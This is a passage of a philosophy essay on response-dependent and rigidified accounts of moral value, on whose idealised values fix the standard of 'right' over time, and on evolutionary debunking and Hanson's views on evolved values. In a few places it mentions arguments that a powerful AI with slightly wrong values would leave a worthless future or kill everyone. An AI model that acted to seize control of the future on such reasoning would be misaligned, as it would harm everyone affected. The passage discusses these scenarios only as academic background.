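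Lewis states the repair clearly but doubts that it works. Koons quotes him as saying that rigidifying seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it. In his own summary of the theory, Lewis writes that it "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, though it doesn't quite imply this.

### Two ways of considering a possibility

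The water example shows why someone might share Lewis's doubt. The claim that the liquid in rivers and taps might be some compound other than H2O has two readings. It could mean that the liquid is in fact H2O but *could have been* another compound. In that case Kripke's verdict applies, and the rivers would have contained fool's water. Or it could mean that the liquid could *turn out to be* another compound. If chemists announced tomorrow that they had been wrong for two centuries and that we had been drinking something else all along, we would conclude that water isn't H2O, not that there had never been any water.

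We can consider a possibility either as an alternative to the actual world or as the way the actual world turns out to be. English usually marks the first with "if it had been" and the second with "if it turns out that".

World G can also be considered in both ways. So far we have treated it as an alternative, but suppose we discover that it is our own world. The gas has been in the air for as long as humans have existed, and our dislike of arena shows is a superficial habit that disappears when anyone fully imagines a show. Actual people would then approve of the shows under ideal conditions, so by the rigidified formula the shows are not wrong.

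Let *v* be the world we take to be actual and *w* the world where the show takes place. The plain formula depends on the disapproval of people in *w*, and the rigidified formula depends on the disapproval of people in *v*. When we treat G as an alternative, *v* is our world as we believe it to be and *w* is G, so the formulas can give different results. When we suppose that our world has turned out to be G, *v* and *w* are both G, so the formulas depend on the same people's disapproval and must give the same result.

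| How we consider G | Plain formula | Rigidified formula |
|---|---|---|
| As an alternative to the actual world | The show is not wrong | The show is wrong |
| As the way the actual world turns out to be | The show is not wrong | The show is not wrong |

The repair changes only the first row. A defender could accept the second row and say that we would have learned something about the shows, since we wanted a theory on which our current opinions can be mistaken. This reply has some force if full imaginative acquaintance reveals something good about the shows that we had missed. It is much weaker if we learn only what the gas has done to us. Most of us would probably conclude that we were nastier than we had thought, not that the shows were fine.

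*The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, turns this reaction into a general objection. The post argues that moral terms apply to a world in the same way whether we consider it as actual or as an alternative. "Water" doesn't behave like this. The objection also threatens the reply to Moore's open-question argument that used water as a model for goodness, because the model is a poor one if "good" and "water" behave differently when we ask what could turn out to be the case.

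The plain formula passes this test because it gives the same verdict in both rows, though most people reject that verdict in each. The rigidified formula gives the verdict most people want in the first row, but a different one in the second. Most people seem to want "wrong" in both rows, and no formula that bases its standard on what people happen to be like can guarantee that.

On a simple ideal observer theory, an act is wrong if perfectly rational and perfectly benevolent beings would disapprove of it. The theory specifies these beings by description instead of pointing to ourselves, so what we turn out to be like doesn't matter. Vallentyne classes this theory as rigid too. But the observers are benevolent only because the theorist stipulates it. Vallentyne raises the further difficulty that most people who make moral judgements are neither perfectly rational nor fully benevolent, so it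 is unclear why the reactions of ideal observers should matter to them.

In *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, Brad Thompson (2006) treats independence from our moral beliefs as part of our notion of moral properties. He writes that slavery was immoral even when many people thought it permissible, and would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. He adds that theories on which moral properties are wholly independent of minds face familiar problems about what these properties are and how we could know about them. Together, these two points explain much of the appeal of a rigidified account.

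Thompson's future example is harder for that account than his past one. The future in which everyone accepts slavery could be the future of the actual world, so adding "actually" doesn't rule out the responses of the people who live in it. If only their beliefs have changed, a response-dependent theorist can say that they would still disapprove of slavery under ideal conditions. If their dispositions have changed too, she has to say that only earlier dispositions count.

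### Is wrongness still up to us?

A rigidified account sounds subjective, since it mentions our responses. Lewis calls his own theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. But Vallentyne argues that rigidified accounts are a form of objectivism.

Vallentyne says that once we fix the people, the world, the time and the conditions, those people's disapproval tracks some feature of acts. Suppose that feature is failure to maximise happiness. Then, on the rigidified account, an act in any world is wrong exactly when it fails to maximise happiness. Because the same acts have both attributes in every world, he concludes that the two are one attribute. Our responses helped us to single it out, but an act can have it in a world where nobody responds to anything. He compares this to the way we pick out water.

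Vallentyne explicitly makes three assumptions. People must be responding to features of the acts, not reacting at random. If several different features each provoke disapproval, then having at least one of them must also count as an attribute. And attributes that belong to the same things in every possible world must be identical. Vallentyne admits that philosophers with a stricter notion of an attribute would object, and might deny, for example, that "weighing two kilograms or moving at twenty kilometres an hour" is a natural attribute of anything. On his looser notion, the objective attribute of wrongness could be having at least one feature from a long, untidy list, where the features have in common only that we disapprove of them.

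The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further reason to resist him. Response-dependence theorists usually distinguish rightness from the features that make acts right. Two people who disagree about whether maximising happiness is what matters may both understand the word "right", and it would be odd if one of them had misunderstood it.

Vallentyne's objectivism also has a limit, as he says in a note. When an account uses the dispositions of the speaker's own society, "wrong" works somewhat like "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking or when. "Abortion is wrong" could therefore express different claims in different worlds or at different times. The attribute we pick out is objective, but which one we pick out depends on our society's dispositions. Chappell's objection to Yudkowsky's theory therefore applies here too, since someone in G who says that arena shows are not wrong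 may be saying something true.

Vallentyne mentions but doesn't pursue a possible solution, which is to let the first use of the word fix its reference for all later speakers, as Kripke does with names. The audience in the year 3000 would then have the same standard as us if they inherited the word from us. But this wouldn't help if the word's first users turned out to have been people like those in G.

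Rigidifying also weakens the connection with motivation that made Lewis's theory attractive. López de Sa states the connection as a necessary truth that we can know without investigation: if something is good, we would desire it under suitably reflective conditions, leaving aside weakness of will. By the rigidified formula, kindness to animals is good in G, but people there could reflect for as long as they liked and never desire it. The connection therefore no longer holds in every possible world. It remains true that, however the actual world turns out, its people would favour what is good in it. A defender can settle for that, as López de Sa acknowledges, but then she can't claim that whatever is good would appeal to everyone in ideal conditions.

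### Responses that detect without making

*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* offers an alternative that gives our responses a smaller role. It builds on an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who says that a thing in any possible world is oval if its shape would look egg-shaped to him, with his senses as they actually are. Someone who knew enough mathematics could describe the oval shapes without mentioning eyes, but the description would be very complicated. Those shapes stand out to us because of how we see, and a mathematician would have no reason to find them more interesting than countless others.

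Yablo calls such properties response-enabled. Our responses enable us to notice them but are not part of what makes a thing have them. If our eyesight had been different and eggs had looked square to us, eggs would still have been oval. *Are There A Posteriori Conceptual Necessities?* explains that Yablo even thinks it is a conceptual truth that Cassini curves (a family of mathematical curves) are ovals, and that we can know this only through experience, by looking at them.

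*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* applies this to wrongness. Kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain, and our abhorrence makes us notice that kicking dogs has something in common with torturing people. In notation close to the paper's, *x* is wrong in a possible world *w* if and only if *x* has in *w* some natural property B such that, in the actual world, people judging under suitable conditions would judge acts with B to be wrong. Someone without our moral feelings could learn to apply the word "wrong" correctly, but only by following our usage, as a blind mathematician could learn to sort ovals.

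This answers one of Koons's main objections, that a reductive response-dependent account gets the order of explanation backwards. Such an account implies that an act is right because it would cause a certain response, whereas Koons thinks we respond as we do because the act is right. If wrongness is response-enabled, the explanation runs the way Koons wants, from the pain to the wrongness and to our abhorrence. On Vallentyne's reading, the rigidified account can give much the same answer, because it also leaves the responses out of the attribute.

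Koons also distinguishes the conditions under which moral talk arises from the conditions under which moral claims are true. He thinks creatures without benevolence could have no morality, but that it doesn't follow that benevolent feelings make anything right. A defender of response-enabled properties can agree with this. The distinction is nearly the same as the one between fixing a word's reference and saying something about what it names.

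But the new formula still contains the words "in the actual world", so it gives the same verdicts as the rigidified formula in the table. If our world turned out to be G, our responses would have been enabling us to detect some other property all along, and "wrong" would name that property. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* does discuss "if it turns out" sentences, and accepts that if our feelings about torture are out of line with moral truth, then torture might not be wrong. Most people can accept that too, because it only supposes that we have made a mistake. It is harder to accept that if our responses under suitable conditions turn out to be different from what we thought, then those responses are correct.

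Another of Koons's objections applies to any version that relies on a particular emotion. After Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, one of the surviving monks felt deep sadness about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger or disgust, and none of these responses seems mistaken. Anger is also a fitting response to mere incompetence, so it doesn't single out what is morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Jesse Prinz's reply that blame consists of a range of emotions, and the one we feel depends on who did what. Lewis largely avoids the difficulty because his account relies on a desire to desire rather than a particular emotion.

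He doesn't avoid Koons's remaining objection, which none of the repairs so far has answered. All these formulas refer to what people would favour or condemn under ideal conditions, as if we each had dispositions unaffected by moral opinion. Koons calls this the myth of the innocent disposition. Our upbringing and moral commitments shape what we are disposed to feel, and more information or more vivid imagining won't necessarily undo that. Under ideal conditions, a campaigner for animal rights would probably still condemn the painless killing of animals for food, and someone else might still accept it. We can't just choose the person with the right commitments, because the theory was supposed to determine which commitments are right. Both live in the actual world, so adding "actually" doesn't help us choose between them.

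## Whose values fix the standard, and at what time

Our descendants will live in the actual world, so the word "actual" in the rigidified formula doesn't exclude their responses. Vallentyne suggests limiting the relevant beings to "actually existing human beings", but that phrase doesn't exclude our descendants either unless we add a date.

The tallest building in the world is the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. Suppose somebody finishes a taller tower in Lagos in 2080. If we describe a world where the builders in Dubai ran out of money halfway up, "the actual tallest building" still refers to the Burj Khalifa. In 2080, however, the same phrase will refer to the tower in Lagos. By contrast, we can say that "the tallest building now" will be only the second tallest in 2080 and still mean the Burj Khalifa. But if the builders had run out of money, the tallest building now would have been some other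 tower. To refer to the Burj Khalifa in both cases, we need to say "the building that is actually tallest now."

A standard for judging our descendants must specify a time as well as a possible world. The word "now" doesn't fix that time for later speakers, because a woman in the year 3000 who speaks of "what people actually value now" means her own contemporaries. She shares our standard only if its definition names a date or she inherits the word "right" from us with its reference unchanged.

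We also have to say which people count. The standard might depend on one person, on her society, or on everyone alive.

### Four candidates

Suppose that by the year 3000 people honour duelling and despise mercy, so they shun men who refuse a challenge or spare a wounded opponent. The person judging them is a romantic alive today who admires duels but thinks the winner should always spare the loser. Most people today value mercy and disapprove of duels. The table shows whether each change counts as better or worse than what most people value today, assuming the majority decides when a group disagrees.

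| Whose values fix the standard | Honouring duels | Despising mercy | Would a speaker in 3000 get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's present values | Better | Worse | No |
| Present humanity's values | Worse | Worse | Only if "present" means our time |
| The values of all humans who ever live | Depends on future births | Depends on future births | Yes |
| Present humanity's idealised values | Open | Very probably worse | Only if "present" means our time |

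If the speaker's present values fix the standard, Yudkowsky's pill causes no trouble. But when the speaker argues about duels with a neighbour who hates them, they use "right" for different standards, so neither contradicts the other. Lewis's theory can lead to the same result. According to Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), who "we" are may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case a person who talks about what is valuable may be speaking only for himself.

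Using the values of everyone alive today avoids that result, but then we need a way to settle disagreements. Majority rule makes wrongness something like a poll result, and makes the majority infallible about its own time. Vallentyne's formula instead requires every relevant person to disapprove. If some approve of an act and others disapprove, he says, the act may be neither permissible nor impermissible. He accepts a small middle category but thinks a large one would make the account implausible. By this rule, our romantic's approval alone could put duelling in the middle category.

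Using the values of all humans who ever live gives no generation a special position, which may make it seem the fairest choice. But if far more people live after the change than before it, mercy will turn out to have been bad all along. To know whether to spare an enemy, we would have to forecast births over thousands of years. A tyrant could make contempt for mercy right by raising enough people who felt it. Requiring unanimity doesn't help much, because arena shows would not be wrong if even one generation loved them, as the Romans did.

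The idealised values of present humanity are the best candidate for the fixed standard, because they allow the people alive today to be mistaken. Perhaps we would come to approve of duels if we learned that people who might have to fight one are far more careful about insulting each other. If our descendants approved of duels, they would then have been right. It is much harder to think of a fact that would turn us against mercy. So we could learn something from the people of the year 3000 and still judge that they had become worse by abandoning mercy.

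People who despise mercy might not care about this verdict. In a reply to López de Sa, the philosopher John McDowell denies that a defender of objective values has to worry about such people, because the defender need not claim that a value affects the desires of someone who is blind to it. McDowell is discussing possible worlds in which we cannot recognise what is good, but the point seems to apply to later times in the actual world as well.

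Using our date may still seem arbitrary, since a Roman philosopher could have proposed the same rule and used his own. The date matters only to the extent that the idealised values of the Romans, of people today and of people in the year 3000 diverge. Likewise, the choice between one person and all of humanity matters only to the extent that individuals' idealised values diverge. The case for saying "ours" therefore rests on how much human beings would still differ after learning the facts and hearing the arguments.

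### How "ours" could shrink to one person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, argues that small differences could matter a great deal. His starting point is Yudkowsky's fear that a very powerful machine with slightly wrong values would create a future with almost nothing of worth in it. Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to other people. (The economist Robin Hanson had already complained that those who fear such machines treat them as alien, though our own descendants may be just as different from us.) We can set the argument out in four premises:

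1. If something arranges the world to satisfy one set of values as fully as possible, the result will be almost worthless by a slightly different set. This is partly a mathematical claim and partly an empirical one.
2. Something will arrange the future in this way. This is empirical.
3. Other people's values differ slightly from mine, and would still differ after we had all reflected. This is empirical.
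4. My own values will change slightly, and not only because I hear good arguments. This is empirical.

It follows that, by my present standard, I should expect little of value from a future that anyone else controls, or even one that I control after I have changed. Carlsmith jokes that "this precise person-moment needs to become dictator", and that it is already too late because the moment has passed. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than a machine that makes only paperclips. But he argues that some common assumptions lead towards the conclusion unless we revise them or add further facts about human beings.

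The reason for the first premise is that two sets of values can agree closely about familiar cases and still diverge about unfamiliar ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would cure a painful disease. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might be content to leave it empty. A powerful optimiser searches possibilities that nobody has compared, and the one that ranks highest by one set of values may be no better than a random one by the other.

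Not every small difference has this effect. Let *U*(*w*) be how good a possible world *w* is by my values and *V*(*w*) how good it is by yours, and suppose the two scores never differ by more than *e*, for any world at all. Let *a* be the best world by my values and *b* the best by yours. Then

*U*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*b*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*a*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*a*) − 2*e*.

So your favourite world falls short of mine by at most 2*e* on my scale. The first premise therefore requires that our values differ a lot somewhere, even if they differ only a little in the cases we normally discuss. Carlsmith grants that the premise's defenders need to say much more about when this happens. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, such as boredom or consciousness. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn to draw faces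 almost never leave out the nose. We would have to find out whether human values differ from each other by whole components, like a missing nose, or only by small variations, like a slightly longer one.

The second premise is a forecast about technology and power. If nobody gains the means to reshape the world so thoroughly, or nobody who has the means wants to use them, the differences between our values may never have such extreme results.

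Carlsmith supports the third premise partly by pointing to friends who disagree with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a disaster if people spent eternity repeating one perfect experience, or lived in machines that gave them pleasant illusions, but some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such a future. Selfishness also makes people's values differ, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Reflection might remove these differences, but Yudkowsky's own writing about machines gives a reason to doubt it. Failed predictions eventually expose false beliefs about the world, but nothing comparable corrects unusual values that are consistent. Carlsmith sees no part of this argument that wouldn't also apply to people.

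The fourth premise needs only small changes, and Carlsmith suggests that a documentary, a love affair or indigestion might cause such a change. This is compatible with the background psychology in *Schwartz Value Clusters in Modern University Students*, which describes values as fairly stable over a lifetime but liable to change with economic development or personal events.

Carlsmith is asking whom we could trust with enormous power, and a person can be untrustworthy by a standard that we all share. But his third premise also casts doubt on whether there is such a standard. If the idealised values of people alive today differ, then "our idealised values" doesn't refer to a single set of values, and a speaker who wants a definite standard may have to use her own. The fourth premise is less of a problem, because a standard fixed by her values today doesn't change when her values do. If she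 becomes crueller next year, she will be worse by that standard. If she instead changes her mind because of an argument that would have persuaded her today, she will be closer to meeting it.

### How much human beings share

Yudkowsky's appeal to a shared human psychology relies on an argument from evolutionary biology. A complex organ depends on many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the genes in every generation. If an organ needed fifty genes and only half the population carried each one, almost nobody would inherit the full set. So the complex parts of the brain, like those of the eye, must be much the same in everyone.

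This is a good reason to think that nearly all of us have the capacity for sympathy, anger, boredom and loyalty, but a much weaker reason to think that we would all give these things the same weight. The Romans had essentially the same capacities and enjoyed the arena. Anyone who thinks they shared our standard has to say that they misapplied it, and the biology doesn't show that. Our descendants may not even have the same capacities. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that advanced technology may let people alter their own nature, some by enhancing their bodies and others by uploading their minds to computers and then modifying themselves.

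Surveys also find a good deal of similarity between groups. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compares groups defined by country, age, income, religious denomination and other traits on 22 variables. The average overlap between two groups' responses was 93 out of 100, and the median difference was about a twentieth of the largest the scale allowed.

Similarity between countries is only limited reassurance, because people within each country may still disagree. If half the people in each of two countries love duels and half hate them, the two countries overlap completely, although each is divided. Values seem to follow a similar pattern. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that in earlier research, values such as equality and helpfulness varied much more within countries than between them. *Burnout among psychotherapists*,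 a study of therapists in twelve European countries, cites similar results from 67 countries and concludes that people differ in their values wherever they come from.

These findings count against giving each nation its own standard, since nationality explains so little about people's values, but they don't show that individuals agree. People who rate the same value equally highly may still have different things in mind. In a study of 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, Hanel and colleagues found several meaningful differences between countries in the behaviour that students took to exemplify a value. Surveys of this kind also record what people value now, not what they would value after hearing the arguments.

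Reflection might make people's values converge, but Carlsmith calls strong convergence a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and Forethought explains why present agreement is weak evidence for it. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will be near each other, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people's values could be close now and still diverge with more reflection. Much of our agreement also concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree about those may disagree about what to do once everyone has plenty of them.

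A fixed standard may need less agreement than a perfect future does. Under Carlsmith's first premise, even a slight disagreement about the ideal form of happiness is disastrous, because the world would be filled with one form. But people could disagree about that forever and all still condemn a man who kills a wounded opponent begging for his life. If so, "right" would have a definite reference for questions about mercy but an indefinite one for questions about the best possible future. Vallentyne's middle category would then contain mostly remote questions, and "ours" could include nearly everyone when judging duels. This modest form of my-values-and-yours agreement seems more likely than full convergence, though no survey has tested that either.

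### Satisfying different values side by side

Carlsmith replies that the dictator is the frightening part of the story. People have never all shared the same values, and they manage to live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep any one person from controlling everything. One reader of the essay added that if we were worse off whenever the world gained people with other values, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us. He doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though he would have a larger share of the power.

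People who want different things can also trade. Forethought imagines a future in which most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each group gets nearly everything it wants.

Everyday life provides plenty of evidence that people with different values can coexist, but much less that they could do so if some were vastly more powerful than others. Carlsmith warns that people who have nothing to trade and can't defend themselves may be treated badly by those who don't care about them. Threats are another danger, because a group can gain by threatening to bring about whatever another group hates most.

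Some values also concern what other people do. Our descendants could confine duelling to a separate district, open only to adults who had agreed to the risks, and many people who dislike duels would tolerate that. But someone who values mercy wants a wounded duellist to live even there. Setting aside a district for duels wouldn't satisfy her or settle whether the people who kill there are wrong.

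## Why newer or fitter does not mean better

Suppose that societies that despise mercy spread over centuries until nobody who values it is left. Their members might defend their values by pointing out that they came after us, and that later generations have often dropped the mistakes of earlier ones. They might also argue that merciful societies competed with theirs and died out, so the survivors' values must have had some merit.

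If "right" names one fixed standard, neither defence works. The argument is short:

1. When we ask whether our descendants' values are better than ours, "better" means that they do better by the fixed standard.
2. The fixed standard concerns such things as whether people survive, how much they suffer, and whether they treat each other fairly. It does not include the date at which people hold their values, or their success in outbreeding rivals.
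3. So neither being later nor having won makes anyone's values better.

Premise 1 only stops the winners from substituting another standard, such as whatever spreads fastest. The argument depends mainly on Premise 2, which is a moral judgement that no theory of meaning can supply. If a whole society, with all its kindnesses and cruelties, existed in the year 1000 instead of the year 3000, hardly anyone would think the earlier date made its values worse. If the people of one valley killed everyone in the next and filled it with their own children, twice as many people might then share the killers' values, but the values would be no better than before. We could be wrong about both cases, but only a remarkable argument could persuade us that the massacre improved the killers' values.

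The conclusion is about what *makes* values better, so a later date can still be evidence that values are better. People in the year 3000 will have had another thousand years to learn facts and hear arguments. But they may also have had a thousand years of propaganda, and we can't tell from the date alone which of these shaped their values.

The same reasoning shows that older doesn't mean better either. The theory doesn't favour our generation, even though the idealised values of people alive today fix what "right" names. A stick in Paris fixed what "one metre" names, but a plank cut in the year 3000 can be exactly a metre long. Likewise, belonging to our century isn't on the list of things that matter. If our descendants comfort strangers as readily as we comfort our own children, and have given up cruelties that we haven't yet noticed in ourselves, then they do better than we do by our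 standard.

### Moore's criticism of Spencer

G. E. Moore made an early version of this argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) against Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Spencer described human conduct as the latest stage of a long evolution and said that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct. Moore accused him of moving from "more evolved" to "better" without an argument. The vocabulary makes this step easy. Calling an animal "higher" can mean that it has more complex organs or that it is worth more, and "fittest" sounds like praise, although in Darwin's theory it means only fittest to survive.

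Moore found Spencer's position unclear, because Spencer also seemed to think that conduct is good when it brings more pleasure than pain. In that case pleasure is the standard, and evolution is at most a sign of where to find it. Moore therefore separated two claims. The first is that we should follow the direction of evolution just because it is the direction of evolution. The second is that evolution has tended to produce better things, so its direction can guide us. The second claim is coherent, but anyone who makes it has to say what is better on grounds other than evolution, and then check whether evolution has tended to produce it.

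The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, criticises the "Panglossian" view that evolution's good trend will continue. The rise of complex organisms from simple replicators is weaker evidence for that view than it seems, because creatures able to wonder about the trend exist only where it happened. We would see the same history even if such a rise were a rare accident. Bostrom adds that even if the rise of intelligent life were nearly inevitable, this would give us no strong grounds for expecting the trend to last.

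A defender of the fixed standard can't adopt Moore's whole case. Moore thought it was a mistake to identify goodness with any natural property, as Spencer did, and by that reasoning Yudkowsky makes the same mistake. The defender has to say instead that Spencer picked the wrong property, which is premise 2.

But Moore's conclusion doesn't require the theory of meaning. Moore was a moral realist, and a realist can rewrite premise 1 so that "better" means closer to the moral truth, keep premise 2, and draw the same conclusion. The argument therefore doesn't support the fixed standard over realism. It does cause trouble for an agent relativist, who judges each person by that person's own standards. On her view, values that win converts become the right values for those converts to live by.

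Evolutionary psychologists today often agree with Moore on this point. In the interview *We Can't Just Lie About Sex Differences*, Stewart-Williams (2026) says that explaining a behaviour is different from justifying it, and that "we shouldn't let natural selection dictate our ethics."

### Selection produced our values too

That remark also raises a question about our own ethics, which natural selection has strongly shaped. If helping people leave more descendants doesn't make values better, why should we trust the values we inherited this way?

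This question is different from Spencer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* treats evolutionary metaethics, which concerns what our origins imply about moral truth, separately from attempts to draw moral advice from evolution. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (2010) likewise distinguishes today's sceptical Darwinists from the old Social Darwinists. The sceptics suspect that what philosophers call morality is camouflage for a psychology that evolved in response to quite different forces.

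Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008) is a dialogue about how a process without love could have produced creatures that love. One speaker explains that mothers love their children because children share their mothers' genes. Mothers also love adopted children, because organisms act on dispositions that spread their ancestors' genes rather than calculating what will spread their own. Friendship between unrelated people is advantageous when they meet repeatedly and can return favours. Devoted friendship is advantageous too, because people can often tell a true friend from a fair-weather one, and someone with many true friends is formidable.

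Gandhi is the hardest case. The second speaker traces his principles to empathy, intuitions about fairness, a taste for simple rules and the human habit of arguing about what everyone should do. That habit evolved in tribal politics, but it can lead a person to conclude that nobody should hurt anyone.

The first speaker still finds it amazing that such an ugly process led to something so beautiful. Evolution produced elephants that starve when their teeth wear out, and gazelles whose pain is not dulled as they die. The reply is that evolution also gave us the values by which we find the result beautiful, so our values naturally rate well when we judge them by their own standards. The economist Robin Hanson later asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours, and Yudkowsky gave much the same answer.

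The dialogue's main point is that a cause is not a justification. A mother who learns why love evolved has no reason to love her children less, since she never loved them in order to spread her genes. She also has no reason to defer to selection about what to value next, because we don't owe it loyalty for having made us. So someone can consistently keep the values selection gave us without welcoming whatever it produces in the next thousand years.

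The sceptic argues that learning what caused a belief can remove our reasons for holding it. She doesn't claim that selection justifies anything, so rejecting that claim doesn't refute her.

### Debunking arguments

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the sceptic's point with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Then you discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief may still be true by luck (one species does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Unlike Yudkowsky's pill, which changed what a man wanted but left killing as wrong as before, the baobab pill raises the question of whether we were ever entitled to our opinion.

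The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection largely shaped our values and that natural selection doesn't track moral truth. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, as Dale and Saad report it, we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be extraordinary luck if the values they passed on matched those truths. Joyce argues that our moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation. He thinks they lack justification because we can explain them without mentioning moral truths.

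Street's argument works best against realists, who have to explain how selection steered us towards truths that don't depend on our attitudes. Yudkowsky uses a similar argument. The speaker in his dialogue says people find flowers beautiful because healthy flowers were a sign of fertile land, where our ancestors could find food. He says it would be too much of a coincidence if the message that flowers are beautiful were also written on the stars.

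If "right" names what our idealised values track, there is no such coincidence to explain, because selection shaped the values that fixed what the word names. Similarly, it isn't luck that our eyes respond to what we call light. This is a real advantage over realism, but the Pebblesorters could claim the same advantage for their word "correct". They would be right that their evolution gives them no special reason to doubt that prime heaps are correct, but they still couldn't give us a reason to sort pebbles.

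Dale and Saad doubt that making morality depend on attitudes solves the problem. They compare morality with etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk table manners by pointing to their origins, because we already think that people's attitudes settle what is polite, and that other attitudes would have made other things polite. Most people who hold that morality depends on attitudes also want moral talk to sound objective and to allow for error and progress. The more of this a theory provides, Dale and Saad argue, the more its defenders have to explain why the debunking argument doesn't apply to it as well. The rigidified account is a clear example, since philosophers added "actually" to avoid the etiquette result. Its defender can answer that there is still no coincidence, because our actual attitudes fix the reference. But the claim that moral truth depends on attitudes isn't itself supposed to depend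 on anyone's attitudes, and Dale and Saad point out that evolution might have led us astray about that too.

Evolutionary facts can also count against a particular moral belief, even if morality depends on attitudes. One example is a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people's attitudes would settle into after reflection with full information, and that, because of certain facts about evolution, her belief wouldn't survive that reflection. Then evidence for those facts is evidence against her belief. Other philosophers have made similar arguments against egoism, our taste for retribution and our preference for our own species.

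The fixed standard can accommodate these narrower arguments, because idealised values already take account of the facts about our origins. If I learned that I want cheats to suffer because such desires once protected small bands of hunters, I might decide that I have no reason to act on the desire, or I might keep it. The mother who learns why she loves her children will certainly go on loving them. In both cases the origin of the feeling matters only because of what else we value, and we can't learn from evolutionary theory which feelings to drop.

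The ambitious version, which concludes that our values are irremediably mistaken, is harder to accept because it leaves us nothing to correct them with. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to discard so many beliefs at once. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not favour the people who outlasted the merciful. Selection would have shaped their values too, and for longer, so a sceptic who distrusts the values it produced earlier has no reason to prefer the later ones.

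### Hanson's criticism

Hanson avoids Spencer's mistake. He argues that people who fear their descendants' values are objecting to something that has always happened, and that preventing it would require too great a sacrifice.

In 2012 Hanson commented on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about machines that might not share our values. He described three long trends: human capacities have grown, the growth has accelerated, and values have changed faster whenever capacities did. As a result, values now change more within a lifetime, and old people have more to dislike in what the powerful young believe. To show that the concern was not specific to machines, he replaced the words for machines in a passage from the paper with "descendants".

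Hanson used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would control everything that affects values to prevent unwanted change. Parents teach their children values, he observed, but we are revolted by the idea of training them so thoroughly that they can't question what they learned. He still thought such control should be considered as an option. In a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he preferred contracts. The old could leave money to the young on condition that they keep certain loyalties, and over long periods interest would make the sums enormous. The law now enforces few such terms, because people dislike letting "dead hands" control the living.

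These are objections to a policy, but the argument about newer and fitter values is not a case for any policy. A mother can think her grown son's values are worse than hers and also think it would be wrong to force him to change. Forcing him may well be worse, by the fixed standard, than any of his beliefs.

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson goes further and predicts what our descendants will value. Evolution favours whatever leads to more descendants in the long run. So far it has given us a messy collection of habits and desires that roughly serve this end. In varied and changing surroundings, creatures who knew that they wanted more descendants could work out better ways to have them. Hanson expects our descendants to become like that with enough further evolution. Governments wouldn't prevent it. If a democracy decided who may reproduce, selection would favour people good at influencing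 democracies.

Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, and by the fixed standard it ought to disturb us. A parent who cares for a child only as a way of getting grandchildren has lost something that most of us value. If the prediction is true, we know which values will prevail, but by Moore's argument against Spencer, it doesn't follow that those values are better.

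The same post has a better argument. If you build a useful bridge, and the effort leaves people like you with fewer descendants, you have helped civilisation today, but fewer people will be inclined to build bridges tomorrow. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off. This is a fair question by our own standard, since future bridges matter as well as present ones. Similarly, mercy can do no further good once nobody is merciful, so someone who cares about mercy has a reason to care whether merciful people have children, or at least pupils. That reason comes from caring about mercy, not from caring about fitness.

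Hanson sees only one escape, which is to stop evolution or nearly stop it. That would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and he fears that civilisation would then slowly rot while clinging to its inherited values. He later added that there may be stable conditions in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, but that they may be hard to maintain. He was still publishing on the theme in 2026, and the title of an October post, *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, sounds more like advice than prediction.

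### Does the argument condemn every changed descendant?

Hanson's sharpest criticism came in September 2025, on the day Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman machines would kill everyone. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that a mind's evolution or training tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would like giant tails. They also argue that few possible minds are joyful or embody value in any way, so we should expect these future machines to contain little of value.

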